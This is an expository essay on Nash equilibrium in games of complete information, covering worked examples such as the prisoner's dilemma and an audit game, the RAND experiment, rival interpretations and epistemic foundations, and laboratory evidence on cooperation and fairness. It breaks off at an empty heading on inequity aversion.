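# Nash equilibrium in games of complete information: how well it predicts play and when to base advice on it

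## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it predicts

In game theory, a game is a situation where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers an "announcement test", which a set of strategies passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. John Nash defined the concept in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Earlier theorists had a full solution only for two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but Nash's definition covers any number of players and any pattern of payoffs. Economists now use it to analyze auctions, bargaining and price competition, and political scientists use it to analyze voting and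 arms control.

### Players, payoffs and what everyone knows

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do in every situation that could come up in the game, including situations that following the plan would prevent.

In a cooperative game, players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and in a non-cooperative game they can't. John Harsanyi explained the distinction this way in a seminar published as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues' *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). Players in a non-cooperative game may still talk (though Nash's own version ruled that out too), but only their own interest gives them a reason to keep their promises.

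Payoffs are utilities, though examples often show them as money. A utility is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered. If Ann would rather split $10 evenly than keep $9 of it, the even split has the higher payoff for her. Some theorists define utility as whatever a player's behavior consistently promotes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, that definition would make game theory no longer an empirical theory, so no observation could refute it. To test the theory, an experimenter has to assume something more specific, usually that subjects want more money for themselves.

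Complete information means that every player's available strategies and payoffs are common knowledge, so everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Players can have complete information and still not know each other's choices when they make their own, as in rock-paper-scissors. A sealed-bid auction usually lacks complete information because bidders don't know what the item is worth to one another. Harsanyi received his share of the prize for extending equilibrium to such games.

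### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. In some games that notion is nearly all one needs, and the prisoner's dilemma is the famous case. Police hold two robbers and can jail each for two years on a lesser charge. If one confesses and the other refuses, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores freedom as 4, two years as 3, five years as 2 and ten years as 0, which gives this table (Player I's payoff comes first in each cell):

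| | II confesses | II refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **I confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **I refuses** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If player II confesses, player I gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing. If II refuses, I gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing. Confessing is therefore a dominant strategy for I, meaning a best response whatever II does, and the same is true for II. Both confess and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both refused. A prior agreement doesn't help, because a player who trusts the other's promise to refuse does best by breaking their own.

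Most games have no dominant strategies, so a more general condition has to do the work. Write s_i for a strategy of player i, s_-i for the strategies of everyone else, and u_i for player i's payoff. A set of strategies s* is a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(s_i*, s_-i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_-i*) for every player i and every strategy s_i.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Mutual confession is an equilibrium because a player who alone switched to refusing would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual refusal is not, since a player who alone switched to confessing would go from 3 to 4. The condition covers only deviations by a single player, not joint ones, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody.

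A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of strategies that are never a best response to any belief about the opponents' remaining strategies. Every strategy that is part of an equilibrium is rationalizable, but many rationalizable strategies are not part of any equilibrium. A maximin strategy has the highest worst-case expected payoff. Confessing is both rationalizable and maximin here, because refusing is never a best response and the lowest payoff from confessing is 2, compared with 0 from refusing.

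### A game with only a mixed equilibrium

A player using a pure strategy chooses one action with certainty, and some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, suppose a taxpayer can cheat or report honestly, and an inspector can audit or not. The taxpayer gets 0 for reporting honestly, gains 10 by cheating undetected, and loses 30 if caught. The inspector gains 8 from an audit that catches a cheat and loses 2 from one that doesn't.

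| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Cheat** | −30, 8 | 10, 0 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching. A taxpayer who is sure of an audit will be honest, but an inspector who is sure the taxpayer is honest won't audit. A taxpayer who is sure of no audit will cheat, but an inspector who is sure the taxpayer is cheating will audit.

An equilibrium here needs mixed strategies, which pick among actions with fixed probabilities. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) shows that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response, and this condition makes such equilibria computable. If one action were worse than another, the player would gain by dropping it. A player who mixes must therefore be indifferent among the actions in the mix, and only the other player's probabilities can make them indifferent.

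Let q be the probability of an audit. Cheating then gives the taxpayer an expected payoff of −30q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 40q. Honesty gives 0, so the taxpayer is indifferent when q = 1/4. Let p be the probability of cheating. An audit gives the inspector an expected payoff of 8p − 2(1 − p), or 10p − 2, and no audit gives 0, so the inspector is indifferent when p = 1/5. In the only equilibrium, the inspector audits a quarter of the time and the taxpayer cheats a fifth of the time.

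The taxpayer's payoffs determine the equilibrium audit rate, and the inspector's payoffs determine the cheating rate. If the government raises the penalty so that a caught cheat loses 70 instead of 30, audits fall to one in eight. Cheating stays at exactly one fifth, rather than falling as one would expect, because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed. It is psychologically strange for people to keep behaving the same way when their own incentives change, so mixed equilibria are a hard test for human subjects.

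At the equilibrium, each player does equally well with any mix of the two actions, so neither has a positive reason to choose the equilibrium mix. Harsanyi raised this at the Nobel seminar as a possible source of instability. He answered that almost all equilibria, including mixed ones, can be reinterpreted as pure equilibria of a game whose payoffs fluctuate slightly at random. Each taxpayer then has a definite preference when choosing, and the randomness comes from their circumstances.

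Reasoning from rationality alone rules out no action in the audit game, because each of the four is a best response to some belief and is therefore rationalizable. Predicting the equilibrium probabilities of a quarter and a fifth requires a further assumption. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that one sufficient condition is mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of each other's rationality, and of each other's conjectures (a player's probabilities for what another player will do).

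Nash proved that every finite game, one with finitely many players who each have finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. The 1951 proof defines a rule that adjusts any set of mixed strategies, one for each player. The rule adds to the probability of each pure strategy the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or zero if switching would bring a loss, and then rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. Any such set is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching. Each player's mix includes at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the mix as a whole, and the rule adds nothing to that strategy's probability. If the player could gain by switching to some other strategy, rescaling would reduce the first strategy's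 probability, and the set would change.

The theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists. A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. In two-person zero-sum games, however, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are also maximin strategies, so each player can guarantee at least that payoff no matter what the opponent does.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

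When players move in turn, the basic condition allows some implausible equilibria. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has one. If the newcomer stays out, its payoff is 0 and the incumbent's is 4. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives the newcomer −1 and the incumbent 0.

"Enter" and "share" form an equilibrium. So do "stay out" and "start a price war if the newcomer enters". Given that plan, the newcomer does best to stay out, and the incumbent loses nothing by the plan because it never has to carry it out. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would get 2 by sharing and 0 by starting a price war, so it would share. To rule out such plans, Selten proposed subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that remains an equilibrium from every point in a sequential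 game. Here only "enter" and "share" qualify. In a short game, one can find such equilibria by backward induction, which means working out the last move first, then the move before it given that choice, and so on back to the start.

### The experiment at RAND

Testing began almost at once. In January 1950, the month Nash's note appeared, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica that the US Air Force funded. They wanted to know, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, whether people would learn to reach an equilibrium, and they persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times in succession. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reproduces the payoffs, which were in pennies:

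| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

This was the first prisoner's dilemma. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, came up with the story about the prisoners soon afterwards for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Defecting is dominant in a single round, and backward induction extends it to all hundred. Both players defect in round 100 because no round follows it. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Equilibrium play would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually made 40 cents and Column 65 cents.

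Row cooperated in 68 rounds and Column in 78, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the players' earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Row alone defected in 18 and Column alone defected in 8. The players kept notes during the game. Row resented earning less than Column and occasionally defected to make up for it. After one of these defections, Column wrote, "The stinker." Both worried about how the game would end. They cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both did in round 100.

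Dresher and Flood read the result as evidence against equilibrium. They thought a rule of splitting the difference would do better, a proposal that appears in Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958). They also printed a reply from Nash, who wrote that the subjects had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate games, so a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. Permanent defection is still the only exact equilibrium. But if each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects ever after, Row could gain at most half a cent by deviating and Column at most one cent, in both cases by defecting in the last round. Nash pointed out that these strategies become a true equilibrium when there is no known last round. He doubted that anyone could reason back through a hundred rounds, and was mostly struck by how badly the pair had cooperated, writing,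 "One would have thought them more rational." He thought a proper test would rotate the opponents and tell nobody the results until the end.

Nash was surely right about the design. Two colleagues who play for pennies and remember every earlier round can't settle much about the single-round game, and Nash and three co-authors warned in 1954 against keeping the same subjects together for repeated play. But his defense also makes the prediction for the hundred rounds less precise. If near-equilibria count, and players may give up on backward induction because the game is long, the prediction fits a great deal of cooperation as well as none. Holt and Roth think equilibrium is useful even when it mispredicts in this way, because one should expect people to have trouble keeping up cooperation that isn't an equilibrium.

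### Three readings and two uses

The quarrel stemmed from a question about what an equilibrium is meant to describe. Nash had given two answers in his doctoral thesis, but the section containing them was left out of the published version (Giocoli 2004, *Nash Equilibrium*).

One view treats equilibrium as what players work out by reasoning when they play a game once and know its whole structure. Nash required that a rational prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it, and that knowing it give none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets the last requirement. Nash conceded that this view was "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

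The other answer, which Nash called "mass action", treats equilibrium as a steady state of experience. In this account, each role in the game has a large population, whose members meet at random, over and over. They need not know the game's structure or reason about it, but they gather evidence on which strategies have worked well. If the frequencies of the strategies settle down, and everyone sticks to strategies that do best against them, the frequencies form an equilibrium. On this reading, one taxpayer in five cheats in the audit game, and nobody has to randomize.

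Later theorists also interpreted equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement. An understanding among the players about how each will play holds without courts or police only if it is an equilibrium. Giocoli, drawing on the economist David Kreps, notes that this interpretation does not explain how the players reach an understanding, what they do without one, or what stops several of them from breaking it together.

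Which evidence is relevant depends on how we interpret Nash equilibrium. Initial play, meaning choices in a game met for the first time and with no feedback, is useful for testing the reasoning account but provides little evidence about the steady state. Play in the fiftieth round against changing opponents is useful for testing the steady-state account but provides little evidence about reasoning. Neither provides much evidence about people who have talked beforehand.

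Equilibrium is used both to predict play and to advise players, and it can suit one use but not the other. Holt and Roth point out that an adviser to *all* the players has to recommend an equilibrium, because under any other advice some player would do better to ignore it while the rest complied. An adviser to one player needs a forecast of what the others will actually do, and equilibrium is only as useful as its forecast is accurate. Suppose the inspector learns that 30 percent of taxpayers cheat, rather than the equilibrium 20 percent. Auditing everyone then earns 1 per case on average, while auditing the equilibrium quarter earns 0.25. The equilibrium strategy is also not as safe here as it would be in a zero-sum game, because auditing a quarter of the time loses 0.5 per case if every taxpayer is honest, while never auditing loses nothing whatever taxpayers do.

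As a forecast for people who have neither an agreement nor long experience of the game, equilibrium rests on a chain of assumptions:

1. The players care about the payoffs in the model.
2. Each chooses a best response, given what they expect the others to do.
3. Those expectations are correct.
4. Where there are several equilibria, the players settle on the same one.
5. Where the equilibrium is mixed, they randomize with the right probabilities.

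Not every game requires all of these assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma needs only the first two, because confessing is best whatever a player expects the other to do. The newcomer with the shop must also foresee the incumbent's reply, and the audit game also requires players to randomize correctly. In a repeated game, players may learn from experience what they would otherwise have to foresee. A failed prediction doesn't by itself show which assumption was wrong. A prisoner who refuses to confess may care about the other prisoner, or may have misread the table.

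## Would rational players reason their way to equilibrium?

On Nash's first interpretation, people who play a game once could work out the equilibrium from the payoffs alone. The first two assumptions in the chain are that players care about the modelled payoffs and choose best responses to what they expect. Even if both hold and are common knowledge, we still need to explain why the players' expectations would be correct.

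### What common knowledge of rationality implies

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, started with a player who assigns probabilities to the opponent's choices, as to any other uncertain event, and maximizes expected payoff. If everyone's rationality is common knowledge, this player can't expect the opponent to make a choice that no belief would justify, or one that makes sense only if the opponent expects such a choice in return, and so on indefinitely. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable, and Bernheim argued that rationality alone rules out nothing further. Pearce (1984) independently developed the same concept in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

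In some games only the equilibrium remains. Say two ice cream sellers each pick one of five spots along a beach. Twenty bathers lie at each spot and buy from the nearer seller, splitting evenly if both are equally near. One seller's sales, out of a hundred, are:

| Own spot | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
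| **2** | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| **3** | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| **4** | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| **5** | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

A seller sells more at spot 2 than at spot 1 wherever the rival stands, and more at spot 4 than at spot 5, so a rational seller avoids the ends. Spot 2 is better than spot 3 only if the rival is at spot 1, and spot 4 is better than spot 3 only if the rival is at spot 5. A seller who knows the rival is rational can rule out both cases. Both sellers therefore choose spot 3, which is the only equilibrium. With seven spots, the reasoning would need a third step, and each seller would also have to know that the rival knows them to be rational.

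In other games the reasoning gets nowhere. This is Bernheim's own example, minus a fourth strategy for each player that isn't rationalizable:

| | B: Left | B: Center | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **A: Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **A: Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Middle and Center form the only equilibrium. But A can justify Top by expecting B to choose Right. B would choose Right if B expected Bottom, A would choose Bottom if A expected Left, and B would choose Left if B expected Top, which completes the circle. These beliefs are all consistent with the payoffs and with both players being rational, so this reasoning rules out none of the six strategies. Two rational players could end up at Top and Left, where A gets nothing, because A wrongly expected Right. They might not even want the equilibrium, which pays each of them 3. Bernheim noted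 that players who keep to the corners and outguess each other equally often would average 3.5.

### Knowing each other's conjectures

In Bernheim's game, then, A needs some knowledge of what B is thinking. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger worked out how much is enough. If each player is rational and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. That is a lot to know. For two players, it is enough that the payoffs, their rationality and their conjectures about each other's play are mutual knowledge, meaning that each player is certain of them but needn't know that the other is. The conjectures then form an equilibrium.

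The proof is short. In the audit game it runs like this:

1. Take any action to which the inspector's conjecture gives positive probability, say cheating.
2. The inspector knows the taxpayer's payoffs, knows the taxpayer's conjecture about audits, and knows that the taxpayer will choose a best response to that conjecture.
3. If cheating were not a best response, the inspector would be certain it won't happen. The inspector thinks it might, so it must be a best response.
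4. By the same reasoning, every action the taxpayer thinks possible is a best response to the inspector's conjecture. Read as mixed strategies, the two conjectures therefore put weight only on best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium.

Suppose the taxpayer expected an audit with probability one half, and the inspector knew this. Cheating would then lose the taxpayer 10 on average, so the inspector would be sure the taxpayer was honest and wouldn't audit. The taxpayer could foresee that, and so couldn't keep expecting an audit with probability one half. The only beliefs consistent with this reasoning are a probability of one quarter for an audit and one fifth for cheating. These probabilities describe what each player expects of the other, so neither has to randomize.

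With three or more players, the second theorem requires that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have learned different things. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

One of Aumann and Brandenburger's counterexamples shows why the conjectures must be common knowledge. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if the coins match. Matt can take a certain 2 or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both coins are fifty-fifty and independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But if Matt has private information that makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch, while each coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails, the bet is worth 2.25 and he makes it. Everyone's rationality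 is common knowledge, everyone knows everyone's conjecture, and any two players agree about the third. The conjectures still aren't an equilibrium, because Matt believes Rowena's and Colin's choices are correlated.

Such a link can be reasonable even if Rowena and Colin choose separately. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, consider an observer who isn't sure whether people in general tend to play safe. To this observer, one person's cautious choice is evidence that the next person will be cautious too.

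To explain how a player might know another's conjecture in a game they play once, Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They make only modest claims for the example. Because it relies on earlier customers, it is closer to Nash's mass-action reading, in which people learn what to expect from experience, than to reasoning from the payoffs.

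Harsanyi gave a bolder answer. He held that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so if two players have only the rules of the game to go on, each can work out the other's conjecture by forming their own. This argument assumes that the rules support only one reasonable assessment. Hillas and Kohlberg give a small game with three different equilibrium outcomes, and concede that equilibrium analysis doesn't show which one the players would expect.

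### Agreements

One argument that rational people should play an equilibrium in a one-time game is that they could tell each other what they plan to do. Another, the minimax argument, starts from zero-sum games. In 2000 the philosopher Mathias Risse examined these and other arguments and concluded that they "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope" (quoted in Frahm, 2016, *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*).

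Players might reach an equilibrium by agreeing on it before they play. An agreement that nobody can enforce will hold only if it is an equilibrium, and once players have agreed on one, each player who expects the others to keep to it has reason to do the same. Bernheim thought this was the most favorable case for equilibrium, though even here a player could rationally break the agreement for fear that another player will. He also pointed out that the bargaining is presumably a game itself, so it needs to be explained too.

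In 1990 Aumann produced an example in which the agreement does nothing at all. It is a version of the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If p is the probability that the other hunter goes for stag, the expected payoff is 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting hare, so stag is worth the risk only if p is at least 7/8. Suppose the two agree to hunt stag. A hunter who means to keep the agreement wants the other to hunt stag, because the payoff is then 9 instead of 0. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because the payoff is then 8 instead of 7. Since either kind of hunter would make the promise, the agreement, in Aumann's words, "conveys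 no information". A hunter who put p at 80 percent before the talk should still put it there afterwards and hunt hare.

The result depends on that extra point. If hare were worth 7 whatever the other hunter did, a hunter set on hare would gain nothing by lying, so the promise would be believable. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this in the laboratory with two-player coordination games. Talk moved play toward the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile where players strictly preferred one choice by the other player, as Aumann had argued.

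According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would lead to the efficient outcome despite Aumann's argument. One reason it might is that people don't always decide what to do before they speak. Aumann's argument is strongest for a hunter who has already chosen hare and is now working out what to say. Someone who makes a promise first, and only then thinks about what to do, may take the promise more seriously.

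### Missing probabilities, transparency and regret

Some of the other arguments don't rely on communication between the players. One starts from the idea that probabilities need a basis. Past frequencies provide one for dice or the weather, but not for a stranger who is trying to predict your choice while you try to predict theirs. If neither player can calculate an expected payoff, the argument goes, the only sensible solution is a pair of strategies that support each other.

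But a player without probabilities can't see that equilibrium is worth playing either, because playing your part makes sense only if you think the other player will probably play theirs. A player with nothing to go on might cautiously choose a maximin strategy. In the audit game, the maximin strategies are honesty for the taxpayer and no audits for the inspector, and that pair isn't an equilibrium. Bernheim rejected the premise that players lack probabilities. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, he took probabilities to be a person's own degrees of confidence, which needn't be based on frequencies. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey used the same idea in 1982 to argue about how to advise a single player.

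The transparency argument is better. Like Nash's first reading, it assumes that there is exactly one rational way to play and that both players can find it. Each can then foresee the other's choice, so the rational way to play must be an equilibrium. The economist Leif Johansen stated this argument as a set of postulates in 1982. According to Hu and Kaneko (2026) in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, one postulate is that the other player can correctly predict any rational decision.

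The weak point is the assumption that there is only one rational way to play. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) allows a theory to recommend several strategies to each player, and the largest such theory that doesn't defeat itself is the whole rationalizable set. Suppose both players in Bernheim's game read in a book that all three of their strategies are reasonable. A player who believes this has no reason to think the book is wrong, because each strategy is a best response to some belief the book allows.

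Risse had a different objection, that players who can see each other's reasoning might abandon an equilibrium together. An equilibrium only discourages a player from switching alone, so if each would switch provided the other did, and each can see this about the other, both switch. Two hare hunters in Aumann's game could reason this way and switch to stag, but two prisoners couldn't, at least on the usual assumptions, because confessing is a dominant strategy.

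People choose before they learn what the others did, so they can regret a rational choice. Bernheim considered a choice rational if it fits a consistent set of beliefs, whether or not it looks best afterwards. The argument from regret for playing an equilibrium is that nobody in one, on learning what the others did, wishes they had chosen differently. But playing your part of an equilibrium doesn't protect you from regret. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0 and regrets it. In the audit game, one side always regrets its choice, even if both follow the equilibrium probabilities exactly.

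### Correlated equilibrium

When Aumann tried to derive equilibrium from rationality, he arrived at a broader concept. Hillas and Kohlberg use a game from Moulin and Vial that works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and both get 0 for a tie.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each strategy a third of the time and expect a payoff of 1. Suppose a referee picks one of the six outcomes without a tie at random and tells each player only their own part. A player who hears "rock" knows that the other was told paper or scissors with equal probability. Rock is worth 1.5, scissors 1 and paper 0.5, so the player follows the instruction. The same holds for the other instructions, and both players expect 1.5. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which each player, knowing only their own part, does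 best to follow it if the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

Players don't need a referee to reach a correlated equilibrium. Aumann proved in 1987 that if they have a common prior and are rational in every situation they consider possible, their choices follow one, whatever private observations they base those choices on.

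This leaves Middle and Center as the only possible play in Bernheim's game. A player who chooses Top rather than Middle must think Right at least 2.5 times as likely as Left. With a common prior, Top–Right must therefore be at least 2.5 times as probable as Top–Left. The same test applied to Left, Bottom and Right in turn shows that Top–Left must be at least 2.5 times as probable as Bottom–Left, Bottom–Left at least 2.5 times as probable as Bottom–Right, and Bottom–Right at least 2.5 times as probable as Top–Right. Top–Right would have to be about 39 times as probable as itself, so its probability is zero. The other corners, and then the remaining outcomes, also have probability zero. The circle of beliefs is possible only if the players disagree about the probabilities without having different information to explain it.

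The main question, then, is whether two strangers should share a prior, and rationality doesn't seem to require it. Harsanyi's principle covers people with identical information, but it assumes that the same information permits only one opinion. The game with the referee shows that even with a common prior, the result may not be a Nash equilibrium.

Frahm argues that Aumann's model can't distinguish players who know each other's strategies from players who merely have beliefs about them. When he separates the two cases, he finds that rational players need not reach a correlated equilibrium and can even cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is possible because he lets a prisoner suppose that, if he chose differently, the other would too. Bernheim held that separate choices "cannot affect each other", and that seems right for two people in separate cells. One prisoner's refusal to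 confess might be a clue to what a similar person would do, but it doesn't cause the other to refuse.

Later work has looked at how much self-knowledge these theorems need. In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, there is an example with three equally likely situations. Player a knows which one has come about, and plays "up" in the first and third and "down" in the second. Player b recognizes the second for certain, but in the first can't rule out the second, and in the third can't rule it out either. A fully self-aware b would notice the lack of certainty and conclude that it can't be the second. This b doesn't notice. The payoffs are:

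| | b: left | b: right |
|---|---|---|
| **a: up** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **a: down** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Against an even chance of up and down, left is worth 1.5 to b and right is worth 1, so b always plays left. But a plays up two thirds of the time, which makes right worth 4/3 and left only 1. Although both players maximize at every point and share a prior, the result isn't a correlated equilibrium. The same work also gives weaker conditions under which both the correlated and the Nash results hold without perfect self-knowledge, improving on conditions that Bach and Tsakas published in 2014. The theorems then apply to more realistic people, but they still assume a common prior.

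### A stricter standard for predictions

Hu and Kaneko defend the reasoning account by changing what counts as a good prediction. Rationalizability requires a player's choice to be a best response to *some* choice the other player might reasonably make, whereas their reading of Nash requires it to be a best response to *every* such choice, with the other player following the same rule. In Bernheim's game, Top fails this stricter test because it is a best response to Right but not to Center. Only Middle and Center pass.

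They think the stricter rule is more rational. A player who needs only some supporting prediction can pick it arbitrarily, and has to imagine the other player being just as arbitrary. A player who treats the other as an independent thinker has to be ready for anything the other's reasoning could lead to. This is a fair complaint about the circle of beliefs, since A has no particular reason to expect Right, but it doesn't make A irrational. Someone who does expect Right, for whatever reason, would lose money by playing Middle.

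The rule also leaves some games without an answer. In matching pennies no pair of pure strategies satisfies it, though Hu and Kaneko think their approach could accommodate players who use a random device. In the stag hunt, both stag with stag and hare with hare satisfy it, but a hunter can't treat both as possible, because stag is a bad response to hare. Hu and Kaneko accept that payoffs and logic can't settle the choice here, and that the hunters need something from outside the game, such as a social norm, to determine which animal to hunt.

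## Do the players care about the payoffs in the model?

Arguments from rationality rely on the assumption that the payoff table describes what the players want. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets only the money, but the payoffs in the theory are utilities, so a prediction may fail only because the table was wrong.

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, showed what this does to a test. A proposer can offer a responder either an even split of 100 or a split that leaves the responder 10. The even split goes through automatically, but the responder can reject the 10, and then both get nothing. If both care only about their own money, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the proposer to offer 10 and the responder to accept. That prediction combines five hypotheses:

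1. The responder prefers getting 10 to both getting nothing.
2. The responder acts on that preference.
3. The proposer knows this, or thinks it likely enough.
4. The proposer prefers keeping 90 to keeping 50.
5. The proposer acts on their own preferences and knowledge.

If a proposer offers the even split, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the offer doesn't show which. Suppose the responder would rather both got nothing than take 10, and the proposer knows it. The even split is then the subgame perfect outcome, so the offer supports the theory it seemed to contradict. Weibull complained that experimenters carefully explain the rules and the money but only assume what their subjects want.

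### Cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas

Because defecting is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, a wrong guess about the other player can't explain why someone who wants only money cooperates.

In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had people play eight versions of the game, all paying each player 500 for mutual cooperation. In the version most favorable to cooperation, defecting against a cooperator paid 600 and mutual defection paid 200. In one of the least favorable, these payoffs were 800 and 400. Students cooperated 49 percent of the time in the first version and 28 percent in the second, and online workers 59 and 42 percent. When another 1,609 online workers played just one version each, between 47 and 64 percent cooperated, depending on the version.

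Players who cared only about money and made no mistakes would not cooperate in any version of the game. Careless choices could explain some of the cooperation, and some of the variation between versions, because cooperating by mistake lost players more money in some versions than in others. But players who make mistakes and still usually choose the option that pays more should cooperate less than half the time, and in several versions most of the online workers cooperated.

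Across the experiments, cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) had instead concluded, from 96 earlier studies, that one-shot cooperation depends mainly on how much a cooperator stands to lose against a defector. When Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed Mengel's data, they found that only 36 of the 73 one-shot or randomly matched games were prisoner's dilemmas in the strict sense, where defecting always pays more and mutual cooperation pays the pair the most. In those games the risk effect was small and statistically insignificant. Thirty-six games may be too few to detect a real effect, but the new experiments varied risk on its own and didn't find one either.

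High stakes don't seem to eliminate cooperation. *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) cites a study of the British television show *Golden Balls*, where contestants cooperated 74 percent of the time for stakes below £500 and 55 percent of the time for larger ones. But the contestants could talk and make promises before choosing, so the show is a poor guide to how strangers play when they can't communicate.

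### Ultimatum and public-goods games

In the full ultimatum game, the proposer offers a share of a sum, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, then in subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest possible amount, or close to it, and the responder accepts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that on average proposers offered 40 percent of the sum and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often. Most responders turn down offers of 20 percent or less, according to the review in *Social preferences across different populations*.

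A generous offer may come from a fair-minded proposer or from a selfish one who fears rejection. Rejections are easier to interpret because the responder already knows the offer and doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. A responder who turns down money is either making a mistake or cares about something besides money.

That preference depends on more than the final amounts. Weibull cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders were more willing to accept a lopsided offer if the only other offer the proposer could have made was worse for the responder.

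In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Wolff's *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by 'Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium'* uses a two-player version in which each player has 15 euros and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 4/3. Each euro contributed returns 67 cents to each player, so the contributor loses 33 cents and the pair gains 33 cents. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant strategy if players care only about their own money. Yet people who play once do contribute. In two of the data sets Wolff uses, the average contribution was 30 percent of the endowment when each euro returned 60 cents to each player, and 48 percent when it returned 70 cents.

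In the data on these games that Dhami and al-Nowaihi summarize, about 30 percent of subjects are free riders, while 64 percent give more when they expect others to give more, though most of them don't match the others fully. Giving nothing isn't a dominant strategy for these conditional contributors, because their best choice depends on what the others will do.

### Inequity aversion

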